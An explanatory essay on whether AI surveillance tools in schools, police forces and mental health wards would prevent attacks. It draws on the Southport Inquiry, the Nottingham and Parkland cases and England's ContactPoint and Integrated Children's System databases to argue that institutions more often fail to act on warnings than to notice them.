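# AI Monitoring in Police, Schools and Mental Health Services That Miss Warnings

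## What does AI monitoring add to a police force, a school or a clinic?

In policing, education and mental health care, AI monitoring is the use of automated systems to scan communications, images, sensor readings or records for signs that someone may be about to come to harm or harm others. It adds to the watching that teachers, nurses and police officers already do. When the software finds such a sign, it produces a flag, which marks a person, message or event as possibly dangerous, and people then decide what to do.

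Much of the American market for AI monitoring in schools grew in response to school shootings, as Ray and Boitey (2026) describe in *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns*. The gun-detection company ZeroEyes was founded in 2018 after the attack on Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Florida. Some attacks, however, happen even though institutions had warnings. The Southport Inquiry (2026) found that several agencies knew of the danger before the attack of July 2024, in which a teenager murdered three girls at a dance class in the north of England, but none took responsibility for it. The proposed remedy, AI monitoring, would give such institutions more warnings, although they failed to act on the ones they had. Whether more warnings help depends on whether an institution failed to detect the danger or failed to act on it.

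### The main kinds of system

The most common monitoring product in schools scans pupils' accounts. In *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss (2025) identified 14 companies selling these services to American schools. They found that with most of these companies, the district gives the company access to pupils' online activity, software searches it, and school administrators receive an alert with the pupil's name and the content that triggered it. Gaggle, one of the largest, covers more than 5.8 million students in over 1,500 districts, according to Cai (2026) in *Beyond the Classroom*.

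Weapon detection systems use software to check camera footage for anything that looks like a gun, and microphones to pick up gunshots or cries for help. Motorola makes one such listening device for school bathrooms. Ray and Boitey report that a student hacked his school's device and could make it send fake gunshot alerts. Motorola later addressed the weakness with an update.

A risk score is a numerical estimate, computed from past records, of how likely a bad outcome is for a person or case. One Florida school district shared grades and attendance data with the local police, who used them to help build a list of "potential future criminals". The school board ended the arrangement after a coalition of 30 organisations campaigned against it.

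On mental health wards, cameras and infrared sensors in patients' bedrooms measure pulse and breathing from a distance, and some systems alert staff to risky activity. These systems have been widespread in England since at least 2018, according to the *Brief guide* from the Care Quality Commission, the country's care regulator.

Finally, technology companies scan what people type into chatbots or post online. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that search ChatGPT conversations for signs of planned violence, and trained staff who review what the tools flag. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. A referral means passing a concern from one organisation or team to another. Half of the 14 companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied offered social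 media scanning to schools.

### From a sign of danger to its prevention

Suppose a boy writes in a school document that he will bring a knife on Friday. The warning helps only if five things happen before then. Someone has to notice the sentence. They have to pass it on to somebody able to judge it. That person has to assess how serious it is, ideally with the boy's earlier history to hand. A named person or body has to take ownership of the risk, which means responsibility for both assessing the danger and seeing that something is done about it. Finally, someone has to act effectively, for example by speaking to the boy and his parents, removing the knife, arranging treatment or calling the police.

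Ownership of a concern means having a job to do before harm occurs. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, which gives the owner a reason to do that job. It is harder to tell who owns a concern and who is accountable for it in a multi-agency arrangement, a formal structure through which police, schools, health and social services share information and decide jointly. Each body can truthfully report that it passed the concern on, even if the concern lacks what the Southport Inquiry called a "destination".

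Account scanning and weapon detection mainly change the first step. Software can read every document on a school's system, including at night and at weekends, which no teacher could do. It also speeds up the second step because alerts go straight to an administrator. The products differ on assessment. O'Daffer and colleagues found that only six of the 14 companies advertised a human team to review automated alerts, so school staff using the other products may be the first people to judge whether an alert means anything. Two companies reported contacting the police themselves, after hours and "as needed". These counts come from company websites in the first half of 2024, and schools may not have received what the companies advertised.

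Risk scores mostly affect assessment. They combine signs an institution already has and rank people by them, so a caseworker with forty files might open the most worrying one first. The Florida list went further and used a score to notice possible danger. It picked out children who had done nothing wrong, treating school absences and poor grades as warning signs.

A ward sensor can change how staff carry out a check without adding a new one. *Oxevision camera-sensors and the care in your room*, from the English mental health service Oxford Health, explains to patients that staff must observe every patient at least once an hour and may do so through the camera instead of entering the room. Sensors can also add real-time alerts to high-risk activity, according to the *Vision based patient monitoring system (VBPMS) policy* of RDaSH, an NHS trust in northern England. The same policy says that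 staff "must remain responsible for the patient".

Chatbot scanning covers more of the chain than the others, but the company doing it has no power over a user's life outside its product. OpenAI's reviewers read a flagged conversation in context and dismiss it, ban the user or send the case for deeper investigation, where staff rate the risk against structured criteria. If they judge the danger to others imminent and credible, they notify the police. The company can still notice a danger and fail to report it. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised after the Tumbler Ridge shooting in Canada because the company had banned an account without alerting the police. When the company does refer a case, the police have to assess it again and decide whether it is theirs to handle.

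None of these systems by itself makes a specific person responsible for each alert, though some school products come close. Twelve of the 14 companies offered a dashboard on which administrators can track responses to alerts, and ten sent after-hours alerts to administrators the school had chosen in advance. A district could use those features to assign every alert to a named person and check later what that person did, but it could also let alerts pile up in a shared inbox.

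### The arithmetic of the chain

A small calculation shows why the weak step matters so much. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that people notice a sign of danger 60% of the time, and that a noticed sign leads to effective action 20% of the time. The second figure covers everything after noticing: passing on, assessment, ownership and action. The share of dangers averted is the product of the two:

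0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12, or 12%.

Suppose the institution installs software that raises noticing from 60% to 90%. It now averts 0.90 × 0.20, or 18%, of dangers. If it had instead kept noticing at 60% and raised effective action from 20% to 50%, it would have averted 0.60 × 0.50, or 30%. Both changes add thirty percentage points to one step, but the second averts three times as many additional dangers. Raising action from 20% to 30% would do as much good as the software. With action at 20%, even perfect noticing would avert no more than 20% of dangers.

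Several smaller failures could together produce the 20% figure, without one scandalous lapse. If staff pass on 80% of the signs they notice, properly assess 70% of those, find an owner for half of what remains, and the owner acts effectively 70% of the time, just under 20% of the noticed signs lead to effective action. Every team except the one allocating responsibility could still have a respectable record.

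The conclusion reverses when noticing is the weak step. If people notice only 20% of signs, and 60% of noticed signs lead to effective action, the institution again averts 12%. Adding thirty points to noticing raises the total to 30%, while adding thirty points to action raises it to only 18%. Some dangers plausibly fit this pattern. If a pupil writes about suicide in a private document at night, even a caring school with a good counsellor may have no way of knowing.

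Improving noticing by thirty points may cost far less than improving action by the same amount, because a school can buy software in a term, while better action may need social workers it cannot hire. Changing one step may also affect the other. In the first example, if the extra flags took up so much staff time that effective action fell from 20% to about 13%, the benefit of better noticing would disappear. Flags could also improve action, because one that arrives earlier, or with the exact words attached, may be easier to act on than a teacher's vague unease.

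### When the flag is wrong

The calculation counts only real dangers, but a monitoring system also produces false positives, flags raised where there was no danger, and someone has to deal with those too. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that point to a real danger. It can be low even for software that rarely errs, because the dangers are rare. In another invented case, a district has 10,000 pupils, ten of whom are in serious danger. The software flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everybody else, about 100 pupils. Staff receive about 109 flags, nine of them correct, so the positive predictive value is roughly 8%.

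A false positive can do harm of its own if people act before they have finished assessing. In Baltimore in 2025 detection software flagged a bag of crisps as a possible weapon while four teenagers waited for a ride home after football practice, as Simpson (2026) relates in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. A school-based officer reviewed the alert and found no threat, but the principal had already called the police, who pointed guns at 16-year-old Taki Allen and handcuffed him. The software made the first mistake. The second was an ordinary failure of communication between two adults in the same school. Similar technology can also be right: an AI detection system in another district identified six real firearms, according to Carder (2026) in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*

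### Duplication and repair

Duplication here means that a new body or system repeats a step that already worked, while repair means that a change strengthens the step that was weak. The same product can do either, depending on the institution. A sensor that alerts nurses to a patient in trouble may be a repair on a ward where they skip the hourly checks at night. The same sensor is duplication on a ward where nurses check faithfully and report what they find, but no doctor changes the treatment. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* require providers to define a technology's intended use when they buy it, which would be a natural time to ask which step is failing.

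A second check can catch signs that the first one missed, but it adds less as the first check improves. Suppose staff already notice 90% of signs and a system independently catches 90% of the rest. The share noticed rises to 99%. If the institution still acts effectively on 20% of the signs noticed, the share of dangers averted rises from 18% to 19.8%. The institution has to weigh that gain against the cost of the system and the time staff spend on its false positives.

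Two reasonable expectations about AI monitoring follow from this. In the hopeful one, institutions are weak at noticing warnings because so much of what people now write and do happens where no responsible adult is looking. Software can monitor this activity around the clock and connect signs that look harmless individually. OpenAI makes this argument about long conversations, where a pattern may be worrying even if no single message is. A dated flag in a named person's inbox should also make it harder to ignore a danger or to deny later having known about it. GoGuardian, which sells schools a monitoring product called Beacon, makes the boldest claim, stating that Beacon has prevented 18,623 students from physical harm since March 2020.

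Sceptics expect that institutions which miss warnings mostly lack people who will take charge of them. More flags would then lead to more referrals, and whoever runs the new system could also say they had passed the matter on. Monitoring might even weaken people's existing ways of noticing trouble. Ray and Boitey write that students report being less willing to talk to adults at school about their own troubles or a friend in crisis because of surveillance, and scanning can't replace the warnings that friends give.

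Alert counts can't show which of the two is right, because both predict that alerts will rise. GoGuardian's product generated more than 122,000 alerts in 2025 in the category it labels "Active Planning", and about 7,000 of them, roughly one in seventeen, were escalated. Those figures measure how often the product flagged something and, at most, how often the alert was passed on. The claim about 18,623 students is about prevention, and it rests on a judgement of what would have happened to each of them without the alert. Testing it would require comparing injuries, deaths or attacks in places with the system and in similar places without it. O'Daffer and colleagues found little research on whether the school products improve outcomes at all.

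## Were the warnings missed because nobody saw them?

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old took a taxi to a children's dance class in Southport and murdered Bebe King, Elsie Dot Stancombe and Alice da Silva Aguiar, who were six, seven and nine. He later pleaded guilty to the murders and to ten attempted murders. The government set up a public inquiry under Sir Adrian Fulford, a retired judge, to establish how someone so well known to public services had been able to carry out the attack. The Southport Inquiry published its Phase 1 report in April 2026, referring to the attacker only as AR.

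People had noticed that AR was dangerous almost five years earlier. By the end of 2019, a helpline, two schools, two police forces, social workers and mental health staff all had some of the evidence. But much of what he did from 2022 onwards was not seen by any agency.

### The services involved

AR lived in Lancashire but his doctor was in neighbouring Sefton, so services from both areas dealt with him. Police, schools and others report concerns about children to Lancashire's Multi Agency Safeguarding Hub, and the hub decides which service should take each case. It could send a case to children's social care, which has legal powers to protect children, or to an "early help" service that families could refuse.

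Prevent is the British government's programme for stopping people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. The Home Office's *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) describes how referrals work. A teacher or nurse who is worried about someone sends a form to the police, and specialist officers assess it. The officers can close the referral, direct the person to another service, or pass the case to Channel if they think the person may be susceptible to radicalisation. Channel is a panel chaired by the local authority, and its members can include police, social workers, teachers and mental health staff. It can arrange mentoring or help with education, but only if the person agrees, or a parent agrees for someone under 18.

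### From the first call to the attack

In October 2019 AR, then 13, contacted Childline, a children's helpline, and said he wanted to kill a pupil who he believed had bullied him. When he mentioned taking a knife to school, Childline told the National Crime Agency, which told Lancashire Constabulary the same day. Two officers went to his home that night. He admitted carrying a knife to school about ten times and said he would have used it if things with the other boy had reached a certain point. The police sent a high-risk referral to the safeguarding hub, which decided that early help could manage the case.

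AR's school expelled him and he moved to The Acorns School, a unit for excluded pupils. When its deputy head asked why he had taken a knife to his old school, he answered "to use it". In November a teacher stopped him researching American school shootings. Lancashire's child mental health service turned down a referral from the school because his doctor was in Sefton. On 4 December the school wrote to a police officer that AR might "fall through the cracks" and that there was "potential for a serious incident". The school made its first Prevent referral the next day.

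On 11 December AR went back to his old school with a modified hockey stick and a kitchen knife, intending to attack the boy he blamed. When staff chased him, he hit another pupil at random. Merseyside Police arrested him.

Several agencies then met three times in five weeks. The forensic mental health service, which advises on young people who may be dangerous to others, missed the first two meetings and hosted the third, where someone said The Acorns School had been left "holding the baby". Nobody identified a lead agency. Prevent closed its case on 31 January 2020. Its officer found no terrorism concern but described AR as extremely vulnerable and in need of the support other agencies were providing. But in March the forensic service closed its file without a structured assessment of the risk to others, saying it could add little until AR had an autism diagnosis. He was diagnosed 77 weeks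 after his doctor asked for an autism assessment. Social care moved his case down to early help, which closed it for the summer.

The Acorns School referred him to Prevent twice more in 2021, in February over Instagram posts praising Colonel Gaddafi's Libyan regime and in April after he looked at material about an attack at London Bridge. The officer who had handled the 2019 referral closed both within about two weeks. The inquiry concluded that all three referrals should have gone to a Channel panel, given what the police unit ought to have known. Counter Terrorism Policing's earlier *Southport attack* (2025) was less critical, finding that the decisions followed the policy of the time. Both findings could be true if the policy was too narrow and the officers had too few facts. *The Prevent Counter-Terrorism Strategy After Southport* describes an earlier case in Plymouth, where a man committed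 murders in 2021 after someone had proposed referring him. Officials there also saw no terrorism risk, because he had no clear ideology.

On 17 March 2022 AR went missing with a kitchen knife, and police found him on a bus. He told the officers he had meant to stab someone so that his social media accounts would be deleted, and he mentioned making poison. They drove him home. Two probationary constables had been left to handle the incident with very little knowledge of his past. The force opened a criminal investigation and quickly closed it, attributing his conduct to mental health. The officers sent another high-risk referral to the safeguarding hub, whose staff tried to reach AR's mother, got no answer and closed the case. His mental health case manager saw him the next day and recorded no change in risk, unaware that he had taken a knife.

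By then AR had bought castor beans, from which he made a crude form of the poison ricin. The inquiry found that police with a remotely adequate grasp of his history would have arrested him that day. They would also very probably have searched his home and learned about the beans and the terrorist training manual on his computer. According to Police Professional's *‘Fundamental failure’ by police and agencies to assess risk*, Lancashire Constabulary accepted that it could have arrested him and did not adequately assess the danger.

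Over the next two years his contact with services declined. When his new school asked the hub for his social care history, the hub refused to share it without a parent's consent. In March 2023 the school, which had not seen him for ten months, asked Lancashire police to check on him. The force declined under its policy on which calls belong to other services, and the hub replied that the case fell below its threshold. Early help closed his case for the last time that September. In February 2024 a mental health worker wrote "none" on a form about whether AR posed risks to others. The mental health service closed his case on 23 July 2024, six days before the attack.

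### Five problems and no destination

The inquiry named five fundamental problems. No agency or multi-agency arrangement took ownership of the risk. Information about AR got lost or diluted between agencies and within them. Staff used his autism, at first suspected and later diagnosed, to excuse his violence. Staff also failed to look into his life online. His parents defended his behaviour, obstructed professionals and withheld what they knew. The inquiry rejected any general link between autism and violence, but found that AR's own traits, including an inability to let small grievances go, made him more dangerous.

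Fulford put the failure to take ownership of the risk first. Concerns about AR had no "destination", meaning that no designated person or agency was responsible for having the danger to the public assessed quickly and, as far as possible, removed. When the inquiry asked witnesses in relevant posts who had been responsible for the risk, they gave no consistent answer.

Part of the explanation is that no service was designed for a boy who might kill strangers for no political reason. Prevent existed to stop terrorism, and police found no ideological cause in AR's belongings even after the attack. Child protection procedures were meant to protect a child from harm, and social workers saw little sign that anyone was harming him. Early help tried to improve parenting and family relationships. A national system supervised dangerous offenders in the community, but it was never likely to take a child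 with his record. Staff could therefore close his case under their own rules while the danger remained.

The chief executive of Lancashire County Council apologised and similarly said that regulation "was not designed for cases like this" (Local Government Lawyer, *Southport inquiry finds “fundamental failure” by any organisation or multi agency arrangement*). The UK Government has published its response. Phase 2 of the inquiry will consider a single responsible agency and is due to report in spring 2027.

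### Where each warning stopped

Most of the serious early warnings reached another agency, but no agency then took responsibility for them. In December 2019, Lancashire's community safety officers considered Prevent the lead agency once it had the referral. Prevent closed the case, relying on the other agencies. Officers who answered emergency calls to the family home thought their job was done once they had told the safeguarding hub, and the hub did not routinely tell them what happened next. Fulford called the result a "merry-go-round". It resembles diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less obliged to act when others could, though gaps in the agencies' legal duties would have produced much the same behaviour.

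Staff noticed other signs but reported them late or not at all. In June 2019 AR called the Manchester Arena bombing "a good battle" in class. His teacher told the school's safeguarding lead, but no outside agency heard of it until December. The Acorns School did not tell Prevent that he had looked up nunchucks or tried to get round its block on his internet access. In October 2021 a council support worker wrote that AR's extreme views might need reporting to Prevent, but the council never reported them. When AR changed schools in March 2022, The Acorns School did send its full safeguarding record, but the new school did not open it until after the attack.

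Only the youth justice service accepted that it had been responsible for managing any of the risk, and it did little about it. It supervised AR for ten months from February 2020, under a court order that followed the hockey stick attack. A worker held three half-hour sessions with him, on knives, victims and anger. AR refused other appointments, and the service responded by seeing him less often. It first assessed his risk of serious harm as medium, apparently unaware that he had said he intended to use the knives he carried, and lowered it to low that December.

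The warnings that nobody in authority noticed were mostly online. During a lesson on 15 November 2019, AR searched repeatedly for images of degloving, an injury in which skin is torn away. The school's firewall did not block the searches, and staff did not notice them. Police examined his devices after the December attack, but used very limited search terms. From 2022, by which time he rarely left the house, he ordered three machetes, a bow and arrows and the materials for ricin without any agency knowing.

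### What better detection might have changed

The degloving searches are the best argument in the Southport evidence for scanning school accounts. The Acorns School had AR's browsing history for that day and meant to give it to Prevent, but no police force received it before the attack, and the Prevent officers did not chase it properly. The officer who closed the referrals told the inquiry that she would have accepted the first one and sent AR to the Channel panel had she recognised what was in the history. Software that flagged the searches as he made them could have shown the school's safeguarding lead the exact words nearly three weeks before the referral. That might have led to the meeting that never took place, but it might not have led to any support, because Channel needed a parent's consent and AR's father disputed the school's concerns.

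School software would have helped less as time went on. AR last attended The Acorns School in February 2022 and went to 0.7% of sessions at his next school. The companies selling him things were better placed to notice him. In one week of January 2022 he ordered castor beans, chemicals and laboratory equipment from Amazon, some of them addressed to a neighbour. None of the items needed an age check. The Police Foundation's *The Southport Inquiry* points to the lack of "online tripwires" that could have signalled such conduct. An automated check on combinations of purchases would have provided new information, unlike another report that he carried knives.

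AR's parents had the clearest warning. On 22 July 2024 his father saw him with a knife and a bow and begged a taxi driver not to take him to his old school. Neither parent told the authorities. On the morning of the attack the family found empty knife packaging, AR left the house, and again nobody rang the police. The inquiry concluded that the attack would not have happened if the parents had done what they morally ought to have. Only a system that read the family's private messages could have alerted the police in their place, and school scanners and ward sensors do not do that.

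The inquiry was less sure that other measures would have prevented the attack. It thought proper arrangements and reasonable resources from December 2019 were "highly likely" to have done so. The Online Safety Act makes platforms protect children from violent content, and the inquiry said an earlier start for it "might" have affected AR's search, minutes before he set out, for a video of a stabbing. It could not be more certain because he often used software that hides a user's location.

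The incident on the bus suggests that better detection alone is not the answer. Police had the knife, and AR himself told them what he meant to do with it. No scanner could have produced a stronger sign. The two constables needed his history, much of which was already in their own force's files. A system that showed them the events of 2019 could have changed the decision by helping them assess a danger they had already noticed.

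### Nottingham and Parkland

On 13 June 2023, Valdo Calocane stabbed to death two students, Barnaby Webber and Grace O'Malley-Kumar, and a school caretaker, Ian Coates, in Nottingham. He then drove a van at three other people. He had paranoid schizophrenia. Hospitals had detained him four times in under two years, and in 2020 a clinician had recorded a fear that he might end up killing someone.

The Care Quality Commission's 2024 review of his care found that his risk assessments played down or left out important details. He often did not take his medication. The community mental health team discharged him to his GP in September 2022 after he stopped engaging with it, although losing touch with him was itself a sign of danger. The same month, a court issued a warrant for his arrest because he had failed to appear on a charge of assaulting a police officer. Nottinghamshire Police had still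 not arrested him when he killed nine months later.

The failure in Nottingham therefore came at a later step than in Southport. A mental health team was responsible for managing the risk and gave up that responsibility, and a police force did not carry out a specific task it had been given. A score or sensor that rated Calocane as dangerous would have repeated what a clinician had already written down, though an automatic reminder about the warrant might have helped. A public inquiry led by Deborah Taylor, a retired judge, began in 2025, and the government asked it to finish within two years.

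The shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida, on 14 February 2018 killed 17 people. Six weeks earlier, a woman who knew the gunman, Nikolas Cruz, had called the FBI's public tip line. She described his guns, his wish to kill people and his posts online, and said she feared he would attack a school. Two days after the shooting, the FBI admitted that its staff should have treated the call as a potential threat to life and sent it to the Miami field office, but had not. The employee who took the call had found an earlier tip about a YouTube comment in which someone using Cruz's name wrote of becoming a professional school shooter. The employee discussed the matter with a supervisor, and the FBI closed it.

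That was a failure to pass on a warning within one organisation, after a person had connected two signs of danger. The Broward County sheriff's office made a different mistake in November 2017, when another caller said Cruz could be a school shooter in the making. The deputy wrote no report and told the caller to contact the sheriff of the next county, where Cruz was then living. Software might have helped the FBI in 2017, when it could not identify who wrote the YouTube comment. But by January 2018 the FBI had Cruz's name and a detailed account from someone who knew him.

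### Hindsight and selection

All three cases look obvious now, which should make a reader suspicious. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 paper *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* reported experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement of it. In one, people read about a war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the chances of four possible results. Those who did not know the outcome gave a British victory about a 34% chance. Another group read the same passage but were told that the British had won, and they judged that the chance of that result had been about 57%. Groups who were told a false result also tended to find that result more likely. The result people were given also changed which facts in the passage they thought relevant.

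In 1996, Susan and Gary LaBine tested a situation closer to the ones these inquiries examine. They described a therapist treating a patient who might be dangerous and asked people whether the therapist had been negligent. People who read that the patient later became violent were more likely to say yes, although the therapist had done the same things in each version.

Officers who handled AR's case saw it among many others. One counter-terrorism officer said in a statement to the Southport Inquiry (2025) that they had no direct memory of the referrals after a career with a very high volume of cases. Another, with nearly 26 years' service, told the Inquiry that they vividly remembered the day of the attack but not the first referral. These accounts suggest that the file did not look exceptional at the time, though that does not excuse the decisions.

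Prevent referrals in England and Wales have since risen to a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025, or about 28 a day, according to Rennolds (2026) in *Extreme right-wing ideology drives surge in referrals to UK anti-terror scheme*. Channel panels discussed 2,159 cases in the same year and took on 1,810, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. More than half of the people referred had no identified ideology. STV News' *Nearly 10,000 people referred to UK anti-terror programme in decade high* counts 818 referrals for a fascination with extreme violence or mass-casualty attacks, the group AR would probably fall into today. Almost none of those people will kill anyone. An investigator who starts from a murder can trace the warnings back through one file, but an officer with 818 files has to judge which of those people, if any, will go on to kill.

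AR's file contained more than a fascination. By the end of 2019 he had carried knives, said he would use them and attacked a pupil. Few referrals are likely to involve all three, so the total number of referrals overstates how hard he was to pick out, at least for anyone who had the whole record.

These inquiries are also a skewed sample, because governments order them after a disaster, and often because the attacker was already known to public services. Fulford says the question of AR's repeated contact with agencies shaped his whole investigation. Such an inquiry is bound to find warnings that somebody noticed. There is no inquiry when a teacher's report leads to a knife being taken away and nothing happens, and an inquiry has less to examine when the attacker gave no sign that any institution could have seen. Inquiries like these, however many there are, therefore cannot show what share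 of all dangers go unnoticed, and they probably make failures to act look more common than they are.

Some of the Southport findings don't depend on hindsight. The Acorns School wrote its warning a week before AR attacked his old school and more than four years before the murders. In January 2020, agencies asked who was in charge and could not agree. Witnesses at the hearings still could not say who had been in charge, even though they knew by then what had happened. Critics accept that AR fell through a gap between agencies but dispute how well the inquiry explained it. Middle East Eye argues that Fulford failed to examine Dovetail, a hub meant to bring police and other agencies together under a local authority coordinator to handle Prevent referrals. If that is right, the region may have had something closer to a responsible body than the report implies, and the question would be why it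 did not work.

The Children's Commissioner for England looked beyond murder cases, at all 4,715 Prevent referrals of children in the year to March 2025, and found that 79% closed without progressing through the programme. At least 65% of the cases that schools and colleges had referred went back to education settings when they closed, and a panel had never discussed 93% of those. So it is common for a school to report a child and then get the case back, as The Acorns School did with the boy it reported. Closing the case is presumably right for most of these children, but the figures do not show how many went back to a school with a plan and a named person to carry it out.

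People have become more willing to report concerns since the Southport attack. Referrals to Prevent rose from 6,922 in the year to March 2024 to 8,778 the following year, according to UK Parliament's *Prevent Statistics 2025* (2025), and have since reached a new record. The Home Office thinks greater awareness after the attack probably explains the rise in referrals about extreme violence. This increase in warnings did not require new software, and the strain has moved to the people who assess them. The National Audit Office's *Reducing Radicalisation* (2026) found good evidence of cooperation on Channel panels and of a positive effect on people who receive support. It also found that panels are discussing more borderline cases, which raises the risk that two local authorities would decide the same case differently. The Home Office had done too little to understand or relieve the pressure,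 the report found, and Prevent had been underspending its budget.

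## Did shared databases solve the problem before AI?

Victoria Climbié was eight years old when she died in a London hospital on 25 February 2000 with 128 injuries. Her great-aunt, Marie-Therese Kouao, had brought her to England the previous spring, supposedly for a better life. A court convicted Kouao and her boyfriend, Carl Manning, of murder in January 2001, and the government asked Lord Laming, a former chief inspector of social services, to hold an inquiry.

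Many people had noticed that something was wrong before Victoria Climbié died. According to *The Victoria Climbié Inquiry* (Laming, 2003), the services that knew of her included three housing authorities, four social services departments, two police child protection teams and a centre run by the children's charity NSPCC. Two hospitals admitted her because staff suspected deliberate harm. Yet the services "knew little or nothing more" about her at the end than at the first referral in April 1999. Haringey council closed her case on the day she died. The inquiry's barrister listed 12 occasions when someone could have stepped in, and Laming thought none of these interventions would have required great skill or much time.

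Ministers responded partly by introducing two computer systems in England over the next few years. ContactPoint was a directory of all England's children, and the Integrated Children's System was a standard way of recording social workers' cases. The systems, which did not use AI, were meant to prevent missed warnings by giving staff better information.

### What Laming asked for

Laming aimed most of his criticism at senior managers, and said the most important change would be a clear line of accountability from top to bottom. He also found that information was passed on poorly, sometimes on slips of paper. At the first hospital a consultant, Ruby Schwartz, diagnosed scabies, and social workers and police took this to mean that nobody had hurt Victoria. "I cannot account for the way other people interpreted what I said," Schwartz told the inquiry. A consultant at the second hospital also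 described a deep misunderstanding, which she recognised only after rereading a letter.

Only one of his 108 recommendations concerned a national database. He suggested that each new contact between a child and a key service could add an entry, gradually building a picture of the child's health, development and education. He wanted a feasibility study and then a pilot before anyone decided whether to build it.

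He also warned that passing on unchecked information can mislead the agency that receives it and give it more than it can process. He doubted the value of the child protection register, the list each council kept of children at risk. Putting a child's name on it did nothing to protect the child, he wrote, and other agencies might wrongly assume that somebody was already helping. A list of pupils flagged by software could lead to the same mistaken assumption.

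### ContactPoint

The ContactPoint database held the name, age and address of each of England's 11 million children, with contact details for their parents, school and GP, according to The Independent. It also showed which other services were working with each child. It held no case notes, so a nurse worried about a bruise could see that a child had a social worker but had to ring the social worker to learn more.

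The ContactPoint directory cost £224 million. Family Law's *ContactPoint database to be scrapped* (2010) gives an estimate that 400,000 people would have had access to it, and dates the national roll-out to November 2009. The project faced delays and security fears throughout. The coalition government that took office in May 2010 had promised to close the database, and switched it off on 6 August 2010, about nine months after the roll-out.

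The minister responsible, Tim Loughton, explained the decision in a statement in Hansard's *Thursday 22nd July 2010* (2010). He called it "disproportionate and unjustifiable" to hold records on every child and open them to so many people. But he accepted that professionals need a quick way to find out whether a colleague elsewhere has worked with a vulnerable child, and said the government was exploring a smaller service for this.

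ContactPoint closed too soon for anyone to learn whether it protected children, so its fate is better evidence about privacy, cost and politics than about whether such a directory works. A directory like it might have helped a little in Victoria's case. Two hospitals admitted her in July 1999, and an entry naming the first would have made it easier for the second to ask about her stay there, though the first might have replied that she had scabies. She could also have been missing from the directory, since immigration officers did not tell health, education or social services about children who arrived with people who appeared to be their parents.

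### The Integrated Children's System

The Integrated Children's System, or ICS, went much further into the daily work of child protection. The Social Work Task Force (2009), a group that advised ministers on reforming the profession, described it as a set of national requirements, not a single computer program. They covered how to assess a child and plan help, what data to collect, and how the records should look. Councils then bought or built software to match, with about 95% using outside suppliers. Officials had conceived the system in 2000, before Laming reported, but the national roll-out began in early 2007. Community Care's *Child protection stifled by £30m computer system* puts the cost of implementing it at £30m.

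Under the system, staff had one day to decide how to respond to a referral. If they chose an initial assessment, a social worker had seven working days to see the child, make enquiries and complete a standard form. The form typically ran to ten pages and had more than twenty free-text boxes. The software recorded each step so managers and inspectors could check that staff had followed the procedure.

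Wastell, White and colleagues (2009), in *The Chiasmus of Design*, studied how this affected the work. From 2007 they followed 15 assessment teams in five local authorities in England and Wales: a London borough, a county, a northern metropolitan borough, a unitary authority and a rural Welsh authority. They spent about 240 days observing and analysing everyday practice, held ten focus groups and 60 formal interviews, and read case files.

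Four of the five authorities received more referrals than they could manage. One team leader said she had to clear 50 from her inbox by the end of the day, and that "we are looking to close cases not open them". Teams sent referrals back to ask for more information or directed them to another agency. Some routinely treated anonymous reports as malicious. Staff said they routinely closed cases about children over 13, reasoning that teenagers must have lived with the problem for a long time and become resilient.

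The deadlines also affected the cases that got through. At one site the software displayed traffic lights to show how much time remained. A social worker who had no reply from a school because of the holidays might decide she had enough information and close the case. In another case a manager pointed out that the wording on the form, "has been seen", didn't specify who had to have seen the child, so the worker could tick "yes" if a teacher had. When the researchers reviewed open cases, they often found that a family had gone through several initial assessments, each more serious than the last, before the department took the case on.

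Staff at every site filled in only the referral at the front of the form and the outcome at the back, skipping the middle, which asked about the child. They called this "front and backing". Some copied the same text into the records of several siblings. In one authority, the researchers examined 65 children's records and found it very hard to piece together any child's story from fragments in separate boxes. The software locked entries after 24 hours, so workers who noticed a badly worded note often left it uncorrected.

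In an article for social workers, White and two colleagues also described a manager who used to divide incoming work with her fellow managers, so that someone was responsible for each case. After the new system sent everything to a single electronic inbox, the managers became confused about who was doing what.

Broadhurst, Wastell and colleagues (2010), in *Performing 'Initial Assessment'*, called such features "latent conditions" for error, psychologist James Reason's term for weaknesses in a system's design that make mistakes more likely. Their argument is persuasive about how staff behaved but weaker on whether children came to more harm, because the researchers did not count injuries or compare these teams with similar ones without the system. Wastell and colleagues described their tone as polemical. They also blamed the rigid procedure and the forms more than the computers, although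 they thought software had left staff less room to work around them.

A government-funded evaluation also expressed "serious reservations" about the system's design and use. Community Care's *Warnings of database flaws buried* reported that the evaluation was still unpublished a year after its completion. The Social Work Task Force surveyed more than 500 users and met front-line staff and suppliers. It found that the great majority of front-line social workers felt poorly supported by the system, though many managers found it useful for checking compliance. Hardly anyone wanted to go back to paper. The Task Force concluded that whatever model of practice a government prefers, "an IT system is not the right way to enforce it".

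The ICS had no single closing date, and councils kept or replaced their own versions. In June 2009 ministers released councils from some of the national specifications and offered them another £6.4 million (Mahadevan, 2009, *Children's minister sets out ICS improvements for councils*). They later set aside £15 million for councils that needed to replace their systems entirely (Community Care, *ICS*), but the next government withdrew the money in 2010 (Digital Health, *Government axes £15m for children's IT*). Years later, Ofsted asked every council in England about these systems, and 79 replied. *Integrated children's systems* (Ofsted, 2018) found that extracting and analysing the data was often difficult whichever supplier a council used.

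Eileen Munro, a professor of social policy, reviewed child protection for the coalition government. In her final report, published in May 2011, she found that the system had become too focused on following procedures, and recommended removing the fixed timescales for assessments. She also set three conditions for social care software: it should preserve the family's story as a whole, adapt easily to local changes, and start from an analysis of what front-line workers need. Mills (2011) quoted these conditions with approval in *Integrated Children's System stop*, and thought the ICS met none of them.

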